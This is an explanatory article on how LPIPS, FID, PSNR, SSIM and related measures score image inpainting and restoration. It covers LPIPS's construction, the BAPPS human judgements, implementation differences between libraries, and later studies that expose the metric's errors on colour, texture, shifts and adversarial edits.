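# LPIPS and FID as measures of image inpainting and restoration

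## What inpainting and restoration are, and how their results are scored

Image restoration recovers an image from a degraded version, such as one that is blurred, noisy, compressed or too small. Inpainting is a type of restoration that fills a missing or masked region, such as a scratch on an old photograph or the gap left by removing a person from a picture. Researchers compare methods for both tasks using numerical scores, and two widely used ones are LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) and FID (Fréchet Inception Distance). LPIPS measures how far a restored image is from the undamaged one, using numbers that a neural network computes from each. FID measures how far a whole set of restored images is from a set of real ones. A lower score on either measure means that the images or sets being compared are more alike.

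### How a test damages an image

One equation covers most of these tasks:

y = A(x) + noise

Here x is the original, undamaged image, A is a known operation that damages it, and the noise is a small random error in each value. A method receives the damaged image y, usually with a description of A, and returns an estimate of x. In inpainting, A amounts to a mask, which marks each pixel as missing or known.

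For concrete settings, Han and Wang (2026), in *FANO*, are a fair sample of current practice, since they take theirs from an earlier method that others also compare against. Their test images are photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, and four of their tasks are these:

- Box inpainting: A deletes a square of 128 by 128 pixels, which is a quarter of the image.
- Random-pixel inpainting: A deletes each pixel with a probability of 0.7, so that about three pixels in ten survive, scattered over the whole picture.
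- Super-resolution: A shrinks the image by a factor of four in each direction. The method must get back to 256 by 256 from 64 by 64, a sixteenth of the pixels.
- Deblurring: A replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three pixels.

All four operations lose information, so many different images could have produced the same y. Ballester, Bugeau and colleagues (2022) base their survey, *An Analysis of Generative Methods for Multiple Image Inpainting*, on this fact. They define inpainting as restoring missing regions "in a way that is not detectable by the observer". This definition does not require the filled region to match the original content.

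Benchmarks start from clean images and damage them deliberately, so that the original is available for scoring. When time or a bad camera has already damaged the material, nobody has the original. *OmniVR* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of material in its test for archival film restoration. One track contains clean footage that was degraded for the test, so each result can be compared with the original. The other contains real archival footage, so it has to use scores that need no original. A drawback of artificial damage is that a method can do well on synthetic scratches and blur but worse on real damage.

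### Three kinds of measure

A full-reference measure compares each result with its own original. LPIPS is one, as are the older PSNR and SSIM, which the next part explains. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004), which introduced SSIM, used the term for any method that assumes a complete, distortion-free image to compare against.

A distributional measure compares a set of results with a set of real images, without matching them one to one. FID is the main example. Suppose a method received a thousand damaged portraits and returned the thousand originals in shuffled order. If the originals also serve as the real images in the comparison, the two sets are identical and the FID is zero. Nearly every full-reference score would be very poor, because each result would be compared with a different person's face. Because FID compares sets, it also cannot measure the quality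 of a single picture.

A no-reference measure scores a result without comparing it to an original, relying instead on a built-in model of what good photographs look like, often a network trained on human ratings. Such scores are the natural choice for old film or real-world snapshots, but they can easily be misleading. *ScaleResfusion* (2026) describes a bias in current no-reference measures towards sharpness, contrast and rich texture. It shows examples in which a rival method gets higher no-reference scores than its own, even though the rival's outputs have visibly stronger artifacts and differ more from the originals. The researchers had an incentive to find such examples, but the originals were available to check against.

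### PSNR and SSIM

The simplest full-reference score starts from the mean squared error, or MSE: subtract the two images pixel by pixel, square the differences, and take the average. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts this error on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 255 in ordinary 8-bit images. Suppose an original has four pixels, of brightness 100, 120, 140 and 160, and the restored version has 110, 120, 130 and 160. The squared differences are 100, 0, 100 and 0, so the MSE is 50. The PSNR is then 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 50), or about 31.1 dB. A higher PSNR is better. Halving every error adds about 6 dB, and a perfect copy has an infinite PSNR.

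*Image metrics*, a draft textbook chapter, gives a PSNR of 30 to 40 dB as a rough range for decent results in compression and noise removal, but warns that the thresholds depend on the task. On photographs of faces, for example, Han and Wang's method averages 34.07 dB for random-pixel inpainting and only 25.33 dB for box inpainting, although the random mask deletes nearly three times as many pixels. Almost every pixel missing under the random mask has a surviving neighbour close by, whereas the middle of the box is 64 pixels from the nearest known pixel, so the method has to invent the content there. A PSNR score therefore means little without knowing what the damage was, and the same is true of LPIPS.

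SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over two images and at each position compares their average brightness, their contrast, and the pattern that remains after subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the contrast. The score is the product of these three comparisons, averaged over all positions, and it equals 1 when the images are identical.

### Where pixel error and eyesight part ways

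PSNR can rank a blank image above one that keeps the original's pattern intact. For example, an original might consist of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (255). Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel swaps the black and white stripes, so every pixel is wrong by 255, the MSE is 65,025 and the PSNR is 0 dB, the worst possible. Blurring the original to an even grey of 127.5 makes every pixel wrong by only 127.5, which gives a higher PSNR of about 6 dB. Yet anyone close enough to make out the stripes would judge the shifted picture to be more like the original.

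The same thing happens with real photographs, though less extremely. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a picture of Einstein in several ways and scored each version. The blurred copy has an MSE of 308, or 23.2 dB. A copy shifted slightly to the right has an MSE of 871, or 18.7 dB, even though the shift barely affects perceived quality. A copy with its overall brightness changed has an MSE of 309, almost the same as the blurred one.

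SSIM fixes only part of this problem. It scores the brightness change (0.987) well above the blur (0.641), as a viewer would, but it still ranks the shifted copy (0.404) below the blurred one.

*Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2022) tested whether people notice shifts of a few pixels. Participants saw pairs of image patches side by side and said whether the two were the same. After the researchers dropped two participants who failed a check, 30 remained, with 150 responses for each size of shift. People called the patches the same in 93.3% of responses when they were identical, 80.7% when they differed by a one-pixel shift, and 56.0% when they differed by two pixels, so a few viewers noticed something even at one pixel. The participants knew that there might be a shift, which probably made them more alert than someone just looking at a photograph.

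MSE goes wrong because it treats an image as a list of separate numbers. Wang and Bovik point out that scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way would change the pictures but not the MSE. MSE also ignores where an error falls. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) notes that a small error on a traffic light or at the edge of a lesion may matter far more than a larger one in a flat background.

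### Features, means and covariance

LPIPS and FID both compare images using features instead of pixels. A neural network trained to recognise objects processes an image in stages called layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called features. Features in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to textures and parts of objects. The network learns these features during training because they are useful for its task. If a photograph of a brick wall is shifted slightly, many of its pixels change, but its features in the later layers can stay very similar. This is why a distance between features is expected to follow human judgement better than a distance between pixels, though experiments are needed to establish how well it does.

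LPIPS compares the features of two images directly. FID compares two sets of images, and it summarizes the features of each set with a mean and a covariance matrix.

Suppose a network computed only two features per image, and three photographs gave the pairs (2, 3), (4, 7) and (6, 5). The mean is the average of each feature, here (4, 5). It says where the set is centred. The covariance matrix is a table that says how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

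| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | 4 |

The diagonal entries are the variances. For feature 1, the distances from the mean are −2, 0 and 2. Their squares add up to 8, and dividing by one less than the number of images gives 4. The entry that links the two features uses the product of each image's two distances from the mean. These products are 4, 0 and 0, and dividing their sum by two gives 2. The positive sign means images high in one feature tend to be high in the other.

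The spread matters because a mean alone is easy to match. A method that restored every damaged portrait as the same average-looking face could have nearly the right mean, but its features would hardly vary, which the covariance matrix would show. *FDIR* (2026), a paper on restoring compressed images, computes FID in the usual way from 2,048 features per image, so each covariance matrix has more than four million entries.

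### Three questions a score may answer

A restored or inpainted image can be judged by how close it is to the original, how real it looks, and whether people prefer it. These criteria are easy to confuse because a perfect restoration would meet all three. An imperfect restoration often does not, and making it look more real can even make it less like the original.

*Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Inpainting* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) notes that someone who deletes a passer-by from a photograph wants a believable background. Because the original contains the passer-by, a method that redrew the person exactly would get a perfect full-reference score but fail at the job. The researchers paid professionals to mark the flaws in 4,795 inpainted images and hid the originals from them, so that they wouldn't mark a filling as flawed merely for being different.

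Full-reference measures assess how close a result is to the reference image. Distributional measures are meant to measure the realism of sets of images, and no-reference measures that of single images. Only people can report which results they prefer. Wang and colleagues argued in 2004 that human evaluation is the only correct method for images that people will view, but they developed SSIM because such evaluation is slow and expensive. Every automatic score is a substitute for human evaluation, and researchers have to check how good a substitute it is against people's judgments.

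People's answers depend in turn on the question they are asked. The human judgements behind LPIPS come mostly from a forced-choice test, in which a person must pick one of two images. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed people two distorted patches and asked which was closer to the original. Someone could pick one patch as closer and still like the other better.

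Ballester and colleagues report closeness to the original and perceptual quality separately, along with the variety of the fillings. Others add human judgments when the automatic scores are disappointing. *An Efficient Training Paradigm for Image Restoration via Improved Fréchet Loss* (2026) presents a method that does not get the best PSNR or SSIM on a standard set of photographs. The paper argues that a model which generates detail may produce something realistic that differs from the original, and it includes a user study as a further test. The explanation is plausible, but the same one could be given for a method that restores badly, and without the human data a reader could not tell the two cases apart.

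PSNR and LPIPS both measure how close a restored image is to the original, but they can rank methods differently. In Han and Wang's results for super-resolution on faces, their own method has the best PSNR of the six they compare, 30.68 dB, with an LPIPS of 0.232. DiffRGD has the best LPIPS, 0.214, but a PSNR of only 29.24 dB.

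## How LPIPS is computed and what human judgements it was fitted to

LPIPS scores, such as the 0.214 and 0.232 in that comparison, are calculated from the features of neural networks. Zhang and colleagues took networks that other researchers had trained to recognise objects, measured distances between their features, and adjusted those distances to agree better with human judgements. In the standard version, only one weight per type of feature is fitted to those judgements, a little over a thousand in all, and the network itself is left unchanged. Most of what LPIPS does therefore comes from the network's training on a different task, naming the object in a photograph.

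### From two images to one number

LPIPS has versions for three networks, AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It uses the features from several of the network's intermediate layers rather than its final output. At each of these layers, the features form a grid. Each location in the grid corresponds to a small region of the image and holds one number for each of the layer's channels. Each number measures how strongly that channel's learned pattern is present in the region.

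torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips* adapts the code that Zhang and colleagues released. Its VGG version uses five layers with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels. For a 256 by 256 pixel photograph, the first layer's grid has 256 by 256 locations and the last layer's has 16 by 16.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Pass both images through the network and record the features at the chosen layers.
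2. At every location, divide the list of features by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that each list has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's features from the other's, channel by channel, and multiply each difference by the weight of its channel.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over all the locations in a layer, then add the layers together.

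As a formula:

d(x, r) = Σₗ (1 / Nₗ) Σᵢ Σₖ [wₗₖ · (aₗᵢₖ − bₗᵢₖ)]²

Here x is the original image and r the restored one, l indexes the layers, i the Nₗ locations in a layer, and k its channels. The scaled features of the two images are a and b, and the weights are w. If every weight is 1, the distance at a location is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two lists of features. Zhang and colleagues call this version uncalibrated.

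### A layer worked by hand

Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one location the original has the features (3, 4) while the restored image has (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, so dividing each by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying these by weights of 1 and 0.5 gives −0.2 and 0.1, and their squares, 0.04 and 0.01, add up to 0.05.

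If the layer has four locations and the images agree at the other three, the layer's score is 0.05 / 4, or 0.0125. In inpainting, most of the picture is often undamaged, and because of this averaging, a filled region contributes to the score roughly in proportion to its area. An equally bad filling therefore gets a much lower score in a small hole than in a large one. LPIPS averages from two inpainting tests are comparable only if the tests use the same masks.

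Now suppose the features are (6, 8) in one image and (3, 4) in the other. Scaling turns both into (0.6, 0.8), so the distance is 0. Scaling keeps only the proportions between channels at each location, not the strength of the network's response, so two images can have different features and still have a distance of zero.

### What people saw and answered

Zhang and colleagues collected a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity) to test whether distances of this kind match human judgement. It contains 484,000 forced-choice judgements of which of two distorted patches is closer to an original. Each patch is 64 by 64 pixels.

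In a forced-choice test, people cannot declare a tie. They also don't have to rate similarity with a number, which different people would do on different scales. The drawback is that each answer records only which version seemed closer, not by how much. Someone who finds two versions almost equally close may give the same answer as someone who finds one of them far worse. The data therefore can't show how visible the difference between LPIPS scores of 0.214 and 0.232 is.

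The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who took about three seconds per answer. The researchers did not control the workers' screens or lighting. To check attention, they mixed in pairs with an obvious answer, such as heavy noise against light noise, and about 90% of the workers got at least 14 of 15 right.

Earlier datasets covered few images. The largest, TID2013, has about 500,000 judgements, but they all concern 3,000 distorted versions of 25 images. BAPPS spreads a similar number over more than 180,000 original patches, so each training example has only two judges and each test example five. The patches were also kept small deliberately. Small patches make it easier to cover the range of possible content, and they show too little of a scene for its meaning to affect the comparison much. They also suit image-generating networks,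 whose training often scores images patch by patch.

The distortions are of three kinds:

- Traditional distortions are ordinary editing operations: changes of lightness or colour, noise, blur, shifts and warps, and JPEG compression. There are 20 of them, plus 308 combinations of two in sequence.
- Network distortions come from 96 small neural networks that had to rebuild an image from a noisy, colourless or shrunken copy. The researchers trained each for only one pass over ImageNet, because they wanted typical network artifacts and not good results.
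- Real algorithm outputs come from published methods for four tasks: super-resolution, video deblurring, colourisation, and frame interpolation, which invents the frames between two frames of a video.

Zhang and colleagues' poster lists 303,000 answers for training, 47,000 for testing on new patches with the artificial distortions, and 135,000 for testing on real algorithms. The training data included no output from real restoration algorithms.

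People choosing the closer patch can also decide for themselves what "closer" means, and may care more about colour than sharpness, for example. So the researchers also ran a test of just-noticeable differences, in which every question had a correct answer. People saw an original patch for one second and, after a quarter-second gap, another patch for one second, then said whether the two were the same. Three people judged each of 9,600 distorted pairs, giving 28,800 answers in addition to the 484,000. A good measure should give its smallest distances to the pairs that people mistake for identical.

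People called 27.9% of the distorted pairs the same. Each person also saw 40 check pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise, and people called 70.4% of these the same. They therefore recognised at most 88% of the identical pairs, so answers are noisy even when a question has a correct answer. Across the measures in the study, though, success on the two tests was strongly correlated (0.928). This is good evidence that the forced-choice answers reflect something people see, at least for these distortions and for patches of this size.

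### How the answers set the weights

Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of LPIPS on the answers, which differ in how much of the network the training may change:

- *Lin* keeps the network fixed and learns only the channel weights, 1,152 of them for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG.
- *Tune* starts from the same trained network but lets the answers change everything in it.
- *Scratch* starts from random numbers and learns the whole network from the answers.

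For each training example, the formula gives a distance d₀ from the original to version 0 and a distance d₁ to version 1. A small extra network, G, turns this pair of distances into a predicted probability that a person will pick version 1. The training then minimises

loss = −h · log G(d₀, d₁) − (1 − h) · log(1 − G(d₀, d₁))

where h is 1 if both judges picked version 1, 0 if both picked version 0, and 0.5 if they split. If both picked version 1 and G predicts a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. If G predicts 0.3, it is about 1.20. Training adjusts the weights and G together to bring the average loss down over ten passes through the data. G has no further role after that, and the LPIPS score is the distance alone.

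Training resets any negative weight to zero after every step, since a larger difference in some feature should never reduce the measured distance between two images. In the AlexNet version, about half of the weights end up at zero, including nearly 80% of those in the first layer and 28% in the last.

### How often the measure agrees with people

A measure's score on BAPPS is the average share of judges it agrees with. If four out of five judges picked version 0 as closer to the original, the measure scores 0.8 on that example if it also puts version 0 closer, and 0.2 if it puts version 1 closer. Random guessing would average 0.5.

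Nothing can score 100%, because the judges disagree. In the example above, the best possible answer scores only 0.8. A person scores lower on average, because people sometimes side with the minority. If a fraction p of people pick one version, a person's expected score is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. By this formula, people average 73.9% over the six test sets.

A measure that always matched the majority would score higher than 73.9%, so that figure is not an upper limit. It may also overstate how often people agree. With only five judges, putting the observed fractions into the formula compares each judge's answer with itself one time in five, and those comparisons always count as agreement. If Zhang and colleagues calculated the figure this way, two different people agree only about 67% of the time, which is (0.739 − 0.2) / 0.8.

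The 2018 results, in percent, were these:

| Measure | Artificial distortions (two sets) | Real algorithms (four sets) | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Squared error | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| SqueezeNet, uncalibrated | 78.0 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| AlexNet, uncalibrated | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
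| VGG, uncalibrated | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| SqueezeNet, lin | 79.8 | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| AlexNet, lin | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| VGG, lin | 79.4 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| AlexNet, tune | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| VGG, tune | 81.4 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, scratch | 80.2 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| VGG, scratch | 80.8 | 64.6 | 70.0 |

Uncalibrated networks score between 67.0% and 68.9%. The best, AlexNet, closes a little over half of the gap between the scores of squared error and people. A network with random weights does barely better than squared error, so the gain comes from training rather than the network's structure. Networks trained without object labels, for instance by putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order, scored similarly, between 67.2% and 68.4%.

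For image restoration, the results for real algorithms matter most, and there the advantage is smaller and varies a lot by task. On super-resolution, uncalibrated AlexNet scores 71.7% against 64.7% for squared error. On video deblurring it scores 60.7% against 58.2%, while people score 67.1%. On colourisation, VGG does worse than squared error, at 60.2% against 63.5%, and calibration raises it only to 62.5%.

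Fitting the weights to human answers helped only a little. On the real algorithms, the lin versions gained 1.1 points for SqueezeNet, 0.3 for AlexNet and 1.5 for VGG, and 11 of the 12 individual scores went up. On artificial distortions, the kind it trained on, the tuned VGG scores 81.4%, close to the 82.6% for people. But on real algorithms, all three tuned networks do slightly worse than their lin versions, so it was sensible to stop at the lin versions. Much of what the networks learned from the extra fitting seems to have been specific to those artificial distortions.

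The benefit of calibration looks even smaller in a more recent run of the same test. Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, measured 68.6% for AlexNet without calibration and 68.7% with it, and 66.8% and 66.7% for VGG. Their SSIM score was 60.3%, almost three points below the 2018 figure, so implementation details can shift these scores by more than calibration does. On two other collections of human judgements, calibration slightly lowered AlexNet's rank correlation with people on PieAPP, from 0.550 to 0.542, and slightly raised it on PIPAL, from 0.585 to 0.593.

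The choice of network and layers matters more. In *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023) tested four layers from each of 14 networks, one layer at a time. They found that the best layer of the worst network did about as well as the worst layer of the best one. A network's accuracy at recognising objects did not predict how well it matched human judgements. AlexNet correctly identifies 56.5% of ImageNet test pictures and the much later EfficientNet-B7 identifies 78.6%, yet their average ranks on BAPPS were 5 and 12.5 out of 14. This makes it less odd that LPIPS still uses networks that are long out of date for recognition.

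BAPPS is still used as a benchmark. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives its human ceiling as 83%, which matches the 82.6% human score for artificial distortions. Comparing this ceiling with a measure's average over all six sets would make the measure look much further from human performance than it is.

### What the judgements left out

BAPPS contains no inpainting. The damaged images used to generate its network distortions had noise, missing colour or reduced resolution, but no holes, and none of the four real tasks involves filling them. Raters never compared two fillings of the same hole, so using LPIPS for inpainting assumes that its agreement with human judgements on blur, noise and warping carries over to invented content.

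The question the judges answered also suits inpainting less well than deblurring, because a large hole can have many acceptable fillings that differ from the original.

The judges also saw only patches, never a whole image. In the box inpainting task described earlier, the missing square is 128 pixels wide, so a BAPPS patch would cover only a quarter of it. Judges who saw such a patch could notice a wrong texture, but not that a face had eyes of different sizes or that a wall stopped in the wrong place. LPIPS runs on images of any size, and its later layers respond to larger structures, but the human judgements provide no direct evidence of how well it weighs errors of composition.

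The outputs in BAPPS also predate the use of diffusion models for restoration. The super-resolution results came largely from a 2017 competition, whose methods tended to leave blur and ringing around edges. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, can produce sharp, convincing detail that the original never had, and BAPPS has no examples of such detail. Later tests have found errors in LPIPS that the 2018 figures did not show.

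### Networks, versions and input ranges

LPIPS scores from AlexNet and VGG are on different scales. The networks have different features and numbers of channels, and each has its own fitted weights. Training doesn't align the scales, because the loss depends on the distances only through G, which is fitted separately for each network. If all the distances from one network doubled, G could adapt and predict the same answers. So a score of 0.20 from AlexNet may mean a larger or smaller visible difference than 0.20 from VGG, and a table that mixes the two can rank methods wrongly.

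LPIPS implementations differ in their default network. According to *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, the original package's PyPI page, AlexNet is the default and gives the best scores as a measure. The developers suggest VGG for training or optimising images to lower the distance. The torch-fidelity module offers only VGG. Research groups that use the defaults of different libraries can therefore publish LPIPS figures that should not be compared.

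Versions also cause confusion, partly because LPIPS is numbered separately from its software package. Package 0.1.4, for example, computes LPIPS version 0.1. Users can still select version 0.0, the first release, which had a normalisation bug according to the documentation of IQA-PyTorch, a library of image quality measures. The package also has a setting that turns off the fitted weights and counts all features equally, and papers are still likely to report the result as "LPIPS". The developers ask authors to state which version they used.

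LPIPS implementations also differ in the range of pixel values they take. The original package takes values from −1 to 1, while torch-fidelity takes the usual 0 to 255. IQA-PyTorch has an option called "normalize", on by default, that converts values from 0 to 1. Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)* documents an option with the same name, but it is off by default, so that library takes −1 to 1 unless the option is turned on. If someone supplies values from 0 to 1 to code that takes −1 to 1, the network receives an image with half the contrast, in which black has become mid-grey. The code may not raise an error, because every value from 0 to 1 also lies between −1 and 1.

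The published formula multiplies each difference by its weight and then squares the result, but the released code, as torch-fidelity reproduces it, squares the difference first and then applies the weight. Pihlgren and colleagues also write the weights outside the square. In the toy layer, the squared differences are both 0.04, so the code's order gives 1 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.06 instead of 0.05. Either order can express the same measures, because a weight of 0.5 outside the square equals a weight of √0.5, about 0.71, inside it. However, the released weights are meant for the code's order, and using them in the published formula gives scores that don't match those from the released code.

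## Tests that find errors in LPIPS

The BAPPS figures are averages over many ordinary patch pairs, so they can hide large errors on particular kinds of damage. Later studies have searched for those errors directly. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, looked for images that LPIPS scores as equally damaged but people rate very differently.

JLD, the Jacobian Lens Distance, is their own proposed alternative to LPIPS. It compares two images patch by patch, using features from an early layer of a network trained on unlabelled photographs. Those features can vary in 384 directions, and JLD keeps only the 64 that most affect the network's final output. A second, smaller term compares the final outputs for the two whole images.

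### The gMAD test

Their test, gMAD (group maximum differentiation), compares two measures in four steps:

1. Score a large collection of damaged images with both measures. People have already rated these images.
2. Pick a level of the first measure and keep only the images that score very close to it. According to this measure, they are all equally damaged.
3. Among these images, find the ones with the best and worst scores on the second measure.
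4. Compare the human ratings of these two images. If people rated the first significantly higher, the second measure wins at this level, because it picked up a visible difference that the first one missed.

The measures then swap roles. Saini and colleagues used existing ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, from KADID-10k, a collection of photographs with 25 types of distortion at five strengths each. They tested on 65 originals, which gives 8,125 damaged images, and kept about 162 of them at each of nine levels.

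With LPIPS-VGG (LPIPS computed with the VGG network) held nearly constant, JLD won at all nine levels, and the average gap between the two images was 2.20 opinion points, more than half the length of the scale. With JLD held constant, LPIPS-VGG won at six levels, with an average gap of 0.64 points. So both measures missed some differences in quality, but those that LPIPS-VGG missed were much larger.

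The researchers were testing their own measure, and some of their choices favoured it. They had used human ratings of other KADID-10k photographs to help choose JLD's settings from 245 configurations, which gave JLD an advantage over LPIPS on these 25 distortions. They also ran gMAD against the VGG version of LPIPS, although the AlexNet version agrees better with human ratings of the same images (a rank correlation of 0.824, against 0.724 for VGG). A test against the AlexNet version might have found smaller gaps. Still, the ratings are public and came from other people, and the choice of settings alone seems unlikely to have produced a gap of 2.20 points.

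gMAD picks the most extreme pair at each level, so it shows how large the errors can be but not how common they are. For that, Saini and colleagues took 387,603 pairs in which both images came from the same original and people clearly rated one higher. LPIPS-VGG gave the better score to the higher-rated image in 82.9% of them, only slightly more often than PSNR (81.2%). JLD did so in 93.3%.

### Equal scores and unequal damage

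Saini and colleagues tested whether different distortions with the same LPIPS value get similar human ratings, as they would if the value stood for a fixed amount of visible damage. For each of the 125 combinations of distortion type and strength, they took the median over the 65 originals. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.760 for LPIPS-VGG and 0.931 for DISTS, another learned measure, though DISTS had an advantage because its developers had trained it on KADID-10k. Saini and colleagues also fitted a straight line to predict ratings from LPIPS-VGG, and its predictions were off by more than one opinion point on average for three of the colour distortions.

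In one pair from the same collection, a JPEG-compressed photograph has a rating of 3.67 and a colour-shifted copy only 1.47, yet both LPIPS-VGG and DISTS give the colour-shifted copy the better score.

LPIPS training doesn't prevent such errors, because the forced-choice answers only rank the two images in each pair. A score of 0.3 therefore need not mean the same visible damage for a colour shift as for a blur, or for one photograph as for another.

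The network is also far more sensitive to some changes than to others of the same size. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) measured how quickly the LPIPS distance grows as an image's pixels change slightly in different directions. A change in the most sensitive direction raised the distance roughly 100 million times as much as an equal change in the least sensitive one. People are also more sensitive to some changes than to others, but not necessarily to the same ones as the network.

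Seidler and colleagues took the opposite approach, starting with KADID-10k distortions that people had rated as about equally strong. They compared each metric's scores in one category, such as blur or colour, with its scores across all categories. The mismatch is zero if the two distributions are identical. For LPIPS it was 0.07 for noise but 0.22 for colour, where SSIM had 0.05. LPIPS still had a smaller mismatch than PSNR in all eight categories and than DISTS in seven. The two studies therefore differ on whether DISTS is more consistent than LPIPS, but in both LPIPS is weak on colour.

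### Texture and DISTS

LPIPS compares features position by position, so it can misjudge textures such as grass or gravel. *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares a picture of grass with a JPEG-compressed copy and with a new sample of the same grass. People rated the new sample higher, but LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM all gave better scores to the compressed copy because its blades of grass were in the same positions as in the original.

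Ding and colleagues developed DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) to fix this. For each channel of a modified VGG network, and for the image's own three colour channels, it makes two comparisons:

texture = (2μₓμᵣ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵣ² + c₁)

structure = (2σₓᵣ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵣ² + c₂)

Here μₓ and μᵣ are the channel's averages over the whole original and restored images, σₓ² and σᵣ² are its variances, and σₓᵣ is its covariance between the two. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. DISTS is 1 minus a weighted sum of these comparisons over all 1,475 channels. The weights come from fitting human ratings while keeping the distance between crops of the same texture small.

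Suppose a channel has the values 0, 8, 0, 8 at four positions in the original and 8, 0, 8, 0 in the restored image. Both averages are 4, so the texture comparison gives a perfect 1. Both variances are 16 and the covariance is −16, so the structure comparison gives −1, the worst possible score. DISTS can therefore give a better score for the right texture even when its arrangement is wrong, whereas LPIPS measures only the mismatch at each position.

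A simpler fix is to compare each channel's average, which ignores position. Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, made five pairs of images in which a detailed region moved across a plain background. For all five pairs and each of the three LPIPS networks, position-by-position feature distances ranked a flat colour or random noise closer to the original than the moved copy. Comparing averages ranked all five correctly, and it raised agreement on BAPPS from 67.0% to 69.2% for VGG without fitted weights. But it did worse when the researchers recoloured the background and added stains, because these changed the averages.

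### Small shifts

A one-pixel shift can change which of two images has the lower LPIPS. In their study of whether people notice such shifts, Ghildyal and Liu also moved both distorted patches in each BAPPS example sideways, left the original in place, and counted how often this reversed each measure's ranking of the two patches. With 64-pixel patches and a one-pixel shift, the ranking reversed in 6.8% of cases for LPIPS with AlexNet, 12.3% for squared error and 13.1% for SSIM. With a three-pixel shift, the figures were 9.7%, 28.8% and 32.7%.

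LPIPS is sensitive to small shifts partly because AlexNet's first layer computes features only at every fourth pixel, so a shift changes which parts of a fine pattern it samples. Ghildyal and Liu's shift-tolerant version, ST-LPIPS, computes features at every pixel and blurs them before discarding any. On 256-pixel patches, this reduced how often a one-pixel shift flipped the metric's choice between two images from 2.9% to 0.6%, while agreement with people fell only from 70.7% to 70.5%.

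Shifts lower scores more in the just-noticeable-difference test, in which people judge whether two patches are the same. Bhardwaj, Fischer and colleagues (2020) shifted the originals by two pixels in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, and AlexNet's score fell by about 7 points without the fitted weights and 3 with them. They assumed that the shift would not change people's answers, which is doubtful because Ghildyal and Liu's participants often noticed a two-pixel shift.

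### Deliberate tiny edits

Kettunen and colleagues used optimisation to make LPIPS fail on 30 photographs in two ways. First, they changed a photograph towards a completely different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. With LPIPS-VGG, the result looked nothing like the original and was 16 times as far from it in pixel terms as the noisy copy was. Second, they kept the pixel changes small and made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. The edited photograph still looked almost the same, but its LPIPS distance from the original was 3.1 times the average distance between two different photographs.

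Their remedy, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shift, flip, rescaling and colour change to both images, measures the distance between them, and averages the results over many such changes. With E-LPIPS, the two figures fell from 16 to 3.0 and from 3.1 to 0.63. Agreement on BAPPS was 69.2%, against 68.7% for ordinary LPIPS with VGG in the same test. The main drawback is speed. The developers recommend at least 300 evaluations for a precise score, and each takes about 10% longer than an evaluation of ordinary LPIPS.

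Ghildyal and Liu (2023) ran a larger test in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, using 12,227 BAPPS examples on which all the judges had agreed. They edited the patch that a measure scored as closer to the reference, trying to make the measure choose the other patch. They changed each pixel value by at most about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Of the examples each measure had originally got right, these edits flipped 78% for LPIPS with AlexNet and 88% for LPIPS with VGG, compared with 54% for SSIM, 24% for squared error and 21% for DISTS. Changing a single pixel by any amount flipped 82% for LPIPS with AlexNet. The researchers judged by eye that the edits were invisible and did not test this on other people.

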